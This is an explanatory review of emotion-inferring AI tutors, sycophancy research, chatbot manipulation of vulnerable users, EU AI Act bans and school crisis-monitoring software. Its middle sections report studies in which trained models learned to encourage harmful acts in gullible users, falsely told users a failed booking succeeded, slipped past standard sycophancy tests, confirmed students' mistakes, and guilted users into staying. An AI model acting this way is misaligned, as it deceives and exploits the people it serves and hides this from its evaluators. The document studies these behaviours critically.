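Kar and colleagues tested MathBuddy with 30 participants aged 15 to 55, mostly members of the researchers' university. Participants generally rated the emotion-aware version higher, and their positive expressions lasted slightly longer with it (1.14 seconds compared with 0.93). The difference in expressions was barely significant, and the other two comparisons were not significant. Neither the ratings nor the expressions measure learning. Participants took a six-question maths test before and after using MathBuddy, but Kar and colleagues do not report the scores.

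The text detector found no boredom in the participants' 460 messages, so all the negative labels must have come from the webcam. A European school could not require students to use that webcam. Without it, MathBuddy's detectors would rarely, if ever, have prompted the tutor to motivate anyone, though the language model could still have responded to what students wrote.

### PyTutor: three models label the same messages

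*Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student-AI Tutor Dialogues* examined a much larger set of conversations after they had ended. Over two semesters, 261 undergraduates at three American institutions used PyTutor, a programming tutor that asks guiding questions and withholds full solutions. The conversations contain 16,986 turns, which seem to include the tutor's, since the reported percentages imply about 8,500 student turns.

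Three models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, read each turn. Each model listed up to five emotions in order and rated three things from 1 to 9: valence (how pleasant the feeling was), arousal (how intense it was) and how much the turn helped learning. The researchers gave more weight to ratings for emotions higher on a model's list, then averaged across the three models.

For the emotion label, they chose whichever emotion the most models had listed. As they describe the rule, an emotion's place on the list does not matter, which can produce odd results:

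| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Frustration | Curiosity |
| Model B | Frustration | Curiosity |
| Model C | Confusion | Curiosity |

In this invented case the student is recorded as curious, although no model thought curiosity the best description.

The final labels were neutral for 46% of student turns, confusion for 22%, curiosity for 16% and frustration for 9%. The researchers call the median valence of 5 mildly positive, although 5 is the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 9.

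To study how feelings changed, the researchers divided the valence ratings into thirds, called them positive, neutral and negative, and calculated how often each followed another:

| Current turn | Next positive | Next neutral | Next negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Neutral | 38% | 29% | 33% |
| Negative | 29% | 22% | 49% |

If a state has probability P of continuing, it lasts 1 / (1 − P) turns on average. By this formula, positive states last 2.3 turns, negative states 2.0 and neutral states 1.4. The researchers conclude that students often recover quickly from negative feelings, and that neutral moments are turning points where a tutor could usefully step in.

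Dividing the ratings into thirds may make these changes look larger than they were. Half of all the ratings were between 4 and 5, so both dividing lines must fall in that range, and the neutral band is at most about one point wide. A small error in a rating could move a student from "negative" to "positive". Errors would also make neutral states look especially brief, because a narrow band is easy to leave in either direction.

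Nobody knows how well the labels match what the students felt. The paper's abstract describes what students "typically report", but the researchers did not ask students how they felt, and they acknowledge that they had no human labels for comparison. Using three models reduces errors only if the models make different ones. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of the three is right 78% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is still right only 70% of the time.

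The models are likely to make the same errors because they learned from similar text and receive the same few words as input. A student who types "ok" might be satisfied, bored or about to give up, and three models could easily all label the reply "neutral". The two trained human judges in the AutoTutor work had a similar problem, agreeing with each other much more than with the learners.

### SLOW: predicting how a reply will feel

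Wei, Li and Jiang (2026), in *SLOW*, go further and predict how a student would feel after each reply the tutor might give. The system has four stages:

1. It extracts evidence of knowledge and emotion from the student's message.
2. It estimates what she knows, then checks the estimate by imagining a different level of knowledge and comparing what such a student would typically say.
3. It drafts several replies and predicts the student's emotion after each one.
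4. It chooses what to teach and how, weighing the benefit to her understanding against the emotional risk.

In one example, a student cannot remember the order of some historical events. The system predicts that guiding questions would make her more anxious, so it gives her a few dates to start from instead.

The researchers tested SLOW on 100 written cases, with two experts and a language model scoring the replies. Removing the emotional prediction lowered the overall score by 6 to 24 points out of 100, depending on the model. With GPT-4o mini, SLOW scored 79.6, compared with 65.4 for an ordinary prompt, but cost 6.4 times as much to run. A version that used about as much computation to criticise and rewrite its own drafts scored 71.2, so the extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

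No students took part, so nobody checked whether the predicted emotions were right. The scoring also rewarded replies that looked emotionally sensitive, and a system designed to consider emotions should produce such replies. Wei and colleagues leave open whether the approach improves teaching in real classrooms. It could make teaching worse if the tutor put so much weight on keeping students comfortable that it avoided telling them they were wrong, which is a form of sycophancy.

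### How often an estimate changes the teaching

MathBuddy and SLOW are unusual in connecting an estimate of the student to what the tutor does next. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, examined 88 studies of language-model tutoring published up to August 2026:

| What the study included | Studies |
|---|---|
| An explicit estimate of the student's state | 20 |
| A later action that depended on the estimate | 14 |
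| Both of these, a teaching strategy and a measured outcome | 9 |
| A direct measure of human learning | 10 |

An explicit estimate of the student's state changed what the tutor did in 14 of the 20 studies that had one, or 16% of all 88 studies. "State" here includes knowledge, misconceptions, goals and personal profiles as well as emotions, so at most 14 studies had a tutor that acted on an explicit estimate of emotion. The count excludes language models that respond to a student's feelings without making an explicit estimate.

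Only one study appears in both the third row, which has 9 studies, and the fourth, which has 10. In that study, by Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung and colleagues, a system adjusted the difficulty of practice problems over five months in a high school. Students who got the adaptive sequence did better on the final exam, which they took without AI help, than those who got a fixed one. The system adapted to signals from students' interactions with the tutor, and Adak and colleagues do not describe it as estimating emotions.

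The best recent evidence for emotional support comes from a trial that did not detect students' emotions. *Scaling, Demonstrating and Personalizing* (Worden and Heffernan, 2026) summarises an experiment on ASSISTments with 322 students and 11 teachers. GPT-4o commented on each student's short written answers in a style determined by the experiment's design. Only the affective style helped students on both the next problem and later ones. The other styles helped little or did harm, apparently because some gave away too much of the answer.

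This result suggests that warm feedback can help students learn without any estimate of how they feel. It surprised the researchers, who had expected students to ignore emotional support from software. A replication would be useful, especially because another large analysis found no such benefit. *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,718 moments when undergraduates seemed confused while using a programming tutor. Concrete examples and comparisons in the tutor's reply were linked to whether the student's next message showed understanding, but emotional language had no detectable link.

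The two findings are compatible, because encouragement might help a middle-school student persist without clearing up an undergraduate's confusion about code. The programming study also relied on a language model to label confusion and understanding. It was not an experiment, so students who got examples may have asked questions that were easier to answer.

A tutor can also reduce frustration by responding to mistakes. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), a language model responded to each error with questions that guided the student to the right answer. It had to detect only that an answer was wrong. Students learned more of the skills they practised, became more interested and felt less frustrated. They also practised for nearly twice as long, which could explain some of the learning.

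### Tutors that hear the student's voice

A spoken tutor could pick up feelings that a transcript leaves out, but current models seem to miss mild frustration unless the words also express it. Luo and colleagues used synthetic speech to produce each question in a neutral and a frustrated voice. When the wording was neutral, each of the eight models labelled the frustrated voice as frustrated in at most 3.1% of recordings. People who heard short excerpts judged the voice correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of the models recognised strong, acted anger in most recordings, so they can detect obvious emotion in a voice.

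The researchers could also look inside two of the models. Using the part of each model that processes sound, a simple classifier could tell the frustrated voice from the neutral one in about two-thirds of pairs. Just before the model answered, accuracy had fallen to 61% for one model and 54% for the other. The models evidently take in some information about frustration that has little effect on what they say.

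A later version might use that information without anyone adding an emotion feature. In a European school, this could make a legal voice tutor illegal, because the ban covers inferring emotions from the sound of a student's voice.

Some voice tutors are designed to analyse emotions. In *Decoding Student Minds*, Ben Chaabene, Hammami and Kahloul (2025) tested one with 45 programming students over eight weeks. The tutor estimated stress and motivation from the students' messages and, when they chose to speak, from their voices. Stress fell and motivation rose, but there was no control group, so the students might have become less stressed anyway as they got used to the course.

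### What schools and developers could limit

A tutor that converses freely probably cannot avoid responding to emotional language. A developer can tell the model to ignore feelings, but this controls only what it writes, and the voice experiment shows that a model can contain information about frustration that does not appear in its output. Removing emotional language before it reaches the model would require software that recognises it, which is itself a kind of emotion inference. It would also remove useful information, because a sentence like "I'm so confused about why you multiply the 4" both expresses a feeling and identifies the problem.

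Ignoring feelings could also be unkind. A student who has just called herself stupid should get a better reply than "Incorrect. Try again." Limiting what happens to the tutor's inference afterwards is more practical than having the tutor ignore feelings.

A tutor can use an emotion estimate for one reply and then discard it. MathBuddy similarly does not keep the webcam images it uses. But deleting the labels achieves little if the school keeps the conversations, as with ASSISTments' click logs. Tutors that remember students between sessions need particular care. If a model writes "gets anxious about fractions" in its notes, it has stored an emotion label, even though the developer never created a field for one.

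A tutor that detects frustration can offer an easier step without telling the student she seems frustrated. If MathBuddy had announced each negative emotion it detected, it would have been wrong 43% of the time. A reasonable rule would let the tutor acknowledge feelings a student has stated, but not tell her about feelings she hasn't mentioned.

The tutor that Ben Chaabene and colleagues tested shows instructors each student's stress, motivation and engagement over time, and alerts them to students it classifies as at risk. Such a dashboard could bring help to students who would never ask for it, but it also gives the person who marks their work a record of their apparent moods. For ordinary teaching, the tutor could instead report that a student has failed three exercises on loops, which the instructor can check and knows how to help with.

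Schools can check compliance with these limits more easily than they can check what a model has inferred. They can ask a supplier what it stores, read the model's notes about students and look at the teacher's dashboard. The PyTutor researchers promise that any system they deploy will have an opt-out and a visible sign that it is estimating emotions. An opt-out can switch off labels and reports, but the language model will still respond to the words a student types.

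Discarding everything would make it harder for teachers to check a tutor's decisions. SLOW shows its estimates and the replies it rejected, so a teacher can see why it chose an easier explanation and object if the reason was wrong. An ordinary chatbot may make the same choice without showing why. As a compromise, a tutor could let the student see and correct its estimate during the session, then delete it when she finishes.

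## Models that adapt to a user's vulnerability

An inferred vulnerability is a judgement that a person is easier to influence or harm, either at this moment or in general. A tutor's estimate of a student's anxiety serves as one if the company uses it to stop her from logging off. No published study seems to have documented an educational product exploiting an inferred vulnerability. The best evidence comes from other kinds of chatbot, but some arithmetic shows why a company might be tempted.

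### Why inference makes manipulation pay

Suppose an app can show one of two messages when a user is about to leave. A neutral message, such as "There is one more exercise in this set", adds 2 minutes of use for anyone. A guilt message, such as "I'll be lonely without you", adds 10 minutes for the 20% of users who are anxious, but it annoys the other 80%, who leave a minute sooner than they would with no message.

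| Policy | Anxious users (20%) | Other users (80%) | Average minutes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral message for everyone | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Guilt message for everyone | 10 | −1 | 1.2 |
| Guilt for anxious users, neutral for the rest | 10 | 2 | 3.6 |

A company that cannot tell its users apart does best by sending everyone the neutral message, even if it only wants to maximize time in the app, because most users dislike being made to feel guilty. This also protects the anxious minority. They lose that protection once the app can infer who is anxious, because the company can then send guilt-inducing messages only to them.

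The inference does not have to be very good. Compared with the neutral message, guilt gains 8 minutes with an anxious user and loses 3 with anyone else. If the detector catches a share t of the anxious users and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the result is:

average minutes added = 2 + (0.2 × 8)t − (0.8 × 3)f = 2 + 1.6t − 2.4f

Targeting increases average time whenever t is more than one and a half times f. A detector that catches 70% of anxious students and wrongly flags 20% of the others, the same rates as the invented frustration detector in the ASSISTments example, would add 2.64 minutes on average, even though more than half of the students it flagged would not be anxious. A detector that is far too inaccurate to justify a note in a student's file can therefore still be accurate enough to be used to exploit her.

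Targeting also raises the score when very few people are susceptible. If only 2% of users were anxious, perfect targeting would add 2.16 minutes on average instead of 2. A manager might decide that an 8% gain was not worth the risk of a scandal, but an automatic training process that only maximizes the score would still produce the targeting.

### A model that learned to pick out susceptible users

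Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this happening in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models to earn approval from users simulated by a second model, which gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training then made well-rated replies more likely, and the cycle repeated. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and rarely gave harmful replies at the start.

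In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to give it. The researchers then made the setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. A small group still rewarded encouragement, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

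Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Nobody had told it to look for gullible users, but treating the two groups differently earned better ratings, and the descriptions contained enough information to tell them apart. The model also learned to target users when the descriptions differed in some way other than gullibility.

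Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples to the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this had little effect on the harmful advice. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In another, a booking assistant had learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. With this filtering, it stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

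The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, so the tests did not reveal the problem. This makes sense, because a tester who writes like an ordinary user will get the replies that ordinary users get.

No real people took part in the study, and the researchers wrote the susceptible users so that a model could recognise them. Real students may give fewer clues, and the models were small even by 2024 standards. The result is best read as a warning about training models on users' ratings of their own conversations, where everything the user has typed is available as a clue. Williams and colleagues point out that when a company pays people to rate replies, the model usually has no information about the rater and can't tailor its behaviour to them.

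### Warmth, sadness and wrong answers

A model can also treat vulnerable people worse without being rewarded for it. The best evidence concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. For a student, this usually means the tutor confirms a mistake.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style meant to keep the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the rewritten replies. They then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Some questions also included a sentence about the user's feelings, a wrong answer that the user believed, or both.

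| What the question included | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These are large increases, since the original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which probably describes the worse cases, since the average on plain questions was 7.4. Sadness made a significant difference to the gap, while anger and happiness did not. Users may be least inclined to check the answer when they are sad.

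Training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, blunt style. The cold versions ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better. This suggests that warmth, or something that came with it in the rewritten replies, caused the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the models learn this from people, who also tend to avoid contradicting each other when they write warmly.

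A school or small company is more likely to ask a model to be friendly than to retrain it. The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports a test of such instructions on two models. Like retraining, the instructions increased errors, by as much as 12 to 14 points when the user stated a wrong belief, but the effect was generally smaller and less consistent.

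The warm models did about as well as the originals on a standard set of school maths problems, but those problems do not come from a discouraged student who has already committed herself to an answer. A company that tested its friendly tutor only on maths problems like these could easily miss the weakness. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) similarly notes, in reviewing earlier research, that a model may answer correctly when asked directly and still leave a misconception unchallenged when it comes up in a realistic question.

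### Tutors under pressure to agree

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested models as tutors. Their benchmark, EduFrameTrap, contains 360 common misconceptions in six subjects, including maths and physics. In each conversation, a simulated student holds a misconception and presses the tutor to agree by using advanced jargon that doesn't apply at the student's level, appealing to authority ("my notes say I'm right"), or asking for mercy ("please don't tell me I'm wrong"). The student also shows one of three levels of confidence, for a total of 3,240 conversations.

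The appeal for mercy matters most here because the student offers her own distress as a reason to agree. If the student who got 9 for 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 types, "please don't say it's wrong again", a sycophantic tutor would tell her that her method works, which is kind but teaches her nothing. A better tutor would also be kind, but would explain that she multiplied the x correctly, that the 3 also has to multiply the 4, and that this is her only mistake. Correcting it gives the answer, 17.

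Kasneci and Kasneci tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded. The GPT model yielded more often to authority and appeals for mercy than to jargon, while jargon was a marked weakness of the Claude model. Kasneci and Kasneci present this as evidence that the problem exists in models from more than one company, not as an estimate of how common it is. Language models wrote the misconceptions and the students' arguments, and no real students took part.

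Such conversations are also hard to score, because a tactful correction can look much like politely giving in. Kasneci and Kasneci used two judges and reported how often the judges disagreed. They accept that blunt correction can put students off, and do not count a reply as sycophantic just because it is gentle or cautious. A reply fails only if it endorses or seriously blurs a misconception after the student has pressed for agreement.

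Flattery may affect more than schoolwork. *AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery. Why That's Bad for Students* (Sparks, 2026) describes a study in *Science* which found that flattering chatbots made people more certain they were right and less willing to repair a relationship after a disagreement. A student who asks such a chatbot about fractions and about a quarrel with a friend could get bad help with both.

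### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

Companion apps offer conversations with an AI friend or partner. Most earn money from advertising, subscriptions or paid extras, so the companies that make them have a direct interest in keeping people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six such apps replied when a user said goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and, after four exchanges, sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people then judged whether the app's reply was manipulative. The researchers ran 200 of these conversations on each app.

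In five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37%) were manipulative. An earlier version of the paper gave 43%. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to complain that the user was leaving too soon, followed by suggesting that the chatbot would suffer. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation.

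De Freitas and colleagues write that some apps "actively exploit" the moment of farewell, but the audit cannot show that anyone planned this. The models might have learned it from romantic fiction or from users' ratings. For three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some may have been written to be possessive. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave without pressuring them to stay.

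To find out whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Jessie's reply was one of six, chosen at random, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app:

| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
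|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 48 |
| Says that it needs the user | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral reply did. This is less reassuring than the invented example, in which guilt backfired with most users. Here the dislike appeared later, as an intention to quit, so a company that measured only minutes would miss it. The most effective tactic, the hint, caused no measurable backlash, so user complaints may eliminate the clumsy tactics but not that one. A company could also use inference to limit the needy messages to people who seemed unlikely to quit.

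People stayed because the hint made them curious, not because they were enjoying themselves. Other replies made some people angry, and they stayed to say so. In three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the person was polite about it. People who had chatted for 5 minutes before saying goodbye were as susceptible to the hint as those who had chatted for 15.

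Guilt did not explain any of the effects. De Freitas and colleagues think one short chat may not be enough to make people feel guilty about leaving. They did not report separate results for anxious people, so the 10 minutes in the invented example remain an assumption. The effects were small in absolute terms, since even the hint added only about 82 seconds. The replies did not depend on who the user was. The app only had to infer that the user was about to leave, which users often announce.

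### What carries over to tutors

Williams, Ibrahim, De Freitas and their colleagues did not test AI tutors, and none of their experiments involved children. Some of their results apply to tutoring more than others.

The findings on warmth probably carry over best to tutors, because many tutors are general-purpose models with instructions to be friendly. More than a third of UK students say they have used AI tools for personal or emotional support, according to Times Higher Education's *Universities must respond to students' emotional reliance on AI*. When a student tells a chatbot how she feels before asking about her coursework, she adds the kind of sentence that made the warm models less accurate.

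The targeting that Williams and colleagues found applies to AI tutors only if a company trains its tutor on students' ratings or on how long they keep using it. Ratings are a poor measure of teaching quality because a tired student may well give a thumbs up to a tutor that hands her the answer. A model could learn which students do this most.

Farewell tactics carry over least to software that students use in class, where they stop when the lesson ends. They are more worrying in apps used at home, particularly if the tutor has a name, a face and a memory of past conversations.

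The biggest difference is in what the company wants. Suppose the anxious student is too tired to learn anything in the ten extra minutes. The guilt message would then not improve her score on a test the following week. Agreeing with her mistakes would lower that score, although it might raise her rating of the tutor. So a tutor should be safer in both respects if the company really does judge it on learning.

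Learning takes weeks to measure, but a company can see immediately how many minutes students spend using its program. Educational companies also have a legitimate reason to want more minutes, because a program that students barely use, as in WestEd's trial of MathSpring, cannot teach them much. An employee who designs a message to raise usage may believe that it will help children learn, and may never check whether the extra time helped.

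A tutor optimised for learning can also be rewarded for pressuring students. Anxiety can make a student work harder, so a tutor might raise her test score by making her more worried the night before. The score would not measure her lost sleep or growing dislike of maths.

An auditor could look for such behaviour in tutors by adapting the farewell study. The auditor would invent pairs of students who do the same work and make the same mistakes, but one sounds calm and the other anxious, and have both say goodbye. With 200 goodbyes of each kind, the audit would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in manipulative replies from 10% to 20%. Pairing matters because a tutor might manipulate only the students who seem most susceptible, as the models studied by Williams and colleagues did with users. If those students were 2% of the total, a sample of 200 typical students would contain about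 four of them.

### The European rules on manipulation and exploitation

The European Union's AI Act contains two bans aimed at this kind of behaviour. Unlike the ban on emotion recognition in schools, they apply everywhere, including at home, and cover systems that use only text. But they require significant harm, which the emotion ban does not.

Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerability. It applies if all of these conditions hold:

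1. Someone sells, supplies or uses the AI system.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability that a person has because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
3. The aim or the effect is to distort the person's behaviour materially.
4. This causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(a) protects anyone, vulnerable or not, from subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. To be covered, a technique must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) has no separate requirement about informed decisions, because children and the other groups it protects are already less able to make them.

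Neither ban requires anyone to have intended the harm. The European Commission's guidelines say that "purposefully manipulative" techniques can include those a system learned by itself, for instance by gaming human feedback. A company could therefore break the law with a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, even if nobody asked for manipulation. However, the guidelines do not treat the behaviour as purposeful if it is incidental and the company took suitable precautions.

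A tutor might infer that an eleven-year-old is anxious and tell her it will be sad if she stops. The first condition is easy to meet here. On the second, the company might argue that it exploited her anxiety, which adults have too, and not her age. That argument looks weak, because the guidelines describe children as especially prone to becoming attached to AI systems. One of their examples is a system that imitates human emotion with children, fostering unhealthy attachment and manipulating how long they use it.

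The last two conditions are harder to meet. If she stays ten minutes longer on one evening, the distortion is minor and the harm is not significant, but over 180 school nights the extra time adds up to 30 hours. Even that may do her no harm, since she might spend it learning algebra. A regulator would need evidence of harm such as lost sleep, worsening anxiety or dependence on the tutor. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on how severe, lasting and reversible it is, how it accumulates and how many people it affects, and the threshold can be lower for children.

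The company might also argue that the child was anxious before she used the tutor. The guidelines excuse providers for outside causes they could not reasonably foresee. But the company would find it hard to claim that it could not have foreseen her anxiety if a surviving record showed that its software had estimated she was anxious.

The table applies both bans to some possible cases. The answers are judgements, since courts have yet to settle most of these questions.

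| Case | 5(1)(a), manipulation | 5(1)(b), exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| One guilt message to an anxious child | Unlikely, because the harm is small | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Nightly pressure that makes a child ill | Possible | The strongest case |
| Nightly pressure that makes a lonely adult student ill | Possible | Not covered, because loneliness is not one of the listed situations |
| The same pressure on a student with a long-term anxiety disorder | Possible | Possible, if the disorder counts as a disability |
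| A friendly tutor that confirms a sad student's mistakes | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The bans therefore leave out most of the behaviour that the experiments measured. Neither an extra 82 seconds with a chatbot nor a wrong answer about fractions is significant harm. The threshold is high because the penalties match those for the emotion ban and because, under the guidelines, regulators should interpret the prohibitions narrowly. A low threshold would also put ordinary encouragement at legal risk.

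The 2026 amendment's new bans on sexual material do not change this. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). European consumer law may be more useful against milder pressure. Its rules on unfair commercial practices have no significant-harm threshold, so they could apply to an app that pressures a child into asking her parents for the premium version.

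### Where encouragement becomes manipulation

Good teachers also put pressure on students. A teacher who tells a discouraged student "Don't give up now, you nearly had it" wants to change what the student does next, and chooses those words because the student is discouraged. Adapting to a student's vulnerability can't be enough to make a message manipulative, because then most of the emotional support in affect-aware teaching would be manipulation.

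The Commission's guidelines distinguish persuasion from manipulation mainly by openness and by who benefits. People being persuaded get accurate information, can see that someone is trying to influence them and are free to refuse, whereas manipulation is usually covert, exploits a weakness and benefits the manipulator. One example in the guidelines is an advertising system that secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

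Telling users that they are talking to an AI does not seem to be enough to protect them. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, examines chatbot designs that deceive or manipulate users. According to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots*, the center's researchers argue that such designs can work even on people who know they are talking to a machine, because the designs draw on habits such as returning a favour. The farewell experiments support this, since many participants took care not to hurt Jessie's feelings even though they all knew it was an AI.

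A more demanding test is whether the tutor could tell the student why it sent a message without ruining the message's effect. Saying "I suggested this because you had the first step right and seemed about to give up" would probably not spoil the encouragement, and might even improve it. Saying "I said I would be lonely because anxious students stay longer when I do" would ruin the effect and make her angry. The tutor does not have to announce its estimate each time to pass this test.

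A strict rule against false statements would also prohibit some well-meant designs. To create a bond, one of MathSpring's companions falsely told frustrated students that it sometimes got frustrated with maths problems too. Its developers wanted to help children persist, and human teachers tell similar white lies. But the tutor could have offered almost the same comfort honestly by saying that many students get stuck on this problem, which the software could check in its records.

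A true and well-meant message can also be bad for an anxious student. A tutor that tells her each evening that one more exercise would help may be right every time and still leave her unable to stop. The wording matters less than how the tutor responds when she refuses. A tutor that accepts her first refusal and saves her place is encouraging her, but one that answers each refusal with a new reason to stay is wearing her down, even if the reasons are good.

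A company that is unsure about a message could test it by showing it to a random half of the students who are about to leave, then comparing time spent, later test results and what students say the next day about having stayed. If the message increases both time spent and learning, and most students are glad they stayed, the company can reasonably call it encouragement. If it increases only time spent, it keeps students in front of a screen without helping them learn. The company should also report the results for anxious students separately.

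## Software that scans students' writing for signs of crisis

Students sometimes type things into a computer that they would not tell any adult. Getting help to a student who is thinking about suicide is a far better reason to read her writing than finding out whether she is bored by an algebra lesson.

Tracy Clements, then director of counselling for the schools in Neosho, Missouri, was sceptical of monitoring software until it alerted her that a student had searched for the lethal dose of a medicine. According to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*, she could not reach the parents, so she went to the house. Pills and a glass of water were on the kitchen table. Clements says that because "kids are more honest with Google", the software picked out struggling students before their behaviour changed.

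### How an alert reaches a parent or the police

Gaggle, one of the main American products, covers about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 school districts. Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, an investigation for the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, explain how it works. It scans what students write or search for on a school laptop at any hour, and on their own devices when they log in to a school account. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, adds that it can read emails, documents, links and calendar entries. An alert then goes through several stages:

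1. An algorithm looks for signs of self-harm, suicide, bullying or violence and sends a screenshot to a human reviewer.
2. If the reviewer thinks the problem may be serious, Gaggle alerts the school.
3. If the danger seems imminent, Gaggle phones school officials.
4. The school decides whether to speak to the student, call her parents or involve the police.
5. If nobody at the school answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the student.

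Not every company has human reviewers. For *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies. Twelve said they monitored students around the clock, but only six mentioned a human review team. The study counts Gaggle among the companies without one. This conflicts with Bryan and Lurye's account, probably because the study relied on what companies chose to publish.

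### False alarms and arrests

The Associated Press obtained alert data from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, through a public records request. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. Gaggle flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

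A false-alarm rate of two-thirds is lower than the five-sixths in the invented example of frustration alerts. But if Gaggle's reviewers work as the company describes, a person had already reviewed the false alarms and let them through. The rate also doesn't account for students in danger whom the software missed.

How much a false alarm matters depends on who responds. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told Bryan and Lurye that alerts gave her a chance to meet students she did not know. Techdirt's *Always-On School Surveillance Tech Is Sending Cops To Deal With At-Risk Students* quotes a New York Times report about a girl whose parents had to wake her so that police could question her about something she had typed on her school laptop. The words came from a poem she had written years earlier.

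Police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl in 2023 after Gaggle flagged a school chat. Her friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, and she replied with a joke about killing "all the Mexico's". Her mother says officers strip-searched the girl and kept her in a cell overnight. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment", but Tennessee law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police.

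Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron*, describes an Arizona student who was drafting an email to his teacher about a bad grade. He typed a joke about shooting up the school, read it aloud to his mother and deleted it without sending it. The principal phoned within an hour, and the school suspended him. His family has sued. The software correctly recorded what he typed, and the mistake was to treat the joke as a real intention.

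Alerts can also lead to compulsory medical assessment. School safety officers in Polk County, Florida, said nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years had led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Some of these hospitalisations may have saved lives, but a lawyer who works on such cases told Lurye that many children remember the experience as traumatic.

Nine current and former Lawrence students sued their district in August 2025, alleging that the monitoring violated their privacy and press freedom. Officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the district quietly replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, while the case was under way. A federal judge has ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees because it broke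 the state's open-records law. A jury trial on whether the monitoring was legal is scheduled for January 2027.

### When students know someone is reading

Monitoring relies on students being honest, but it can also make them stop. After she learned about Gaggle, Zoe Reiland, a student in Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. Counsellors in the Vancouver schools see this too, and one said students "find a workaround" once they know the software is flagging them.

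Other students use the monitoring to ask for help. A middle-school student near Seattle who may have been a victim of trafficking wrote messages knowing that staff would read them. This is a good argument for monitoring that students know about, but not for reading writing that they think is private. That happened in Durham, North Carolina, where a teacher promised confidentiality for an assignment on mental health without knowing that the school was testing Gaggle. The Durham school board stopped using the software in 2023, partly because an alert had reportedly revealed a student's sexuality or gender identity to an unsupportive family.

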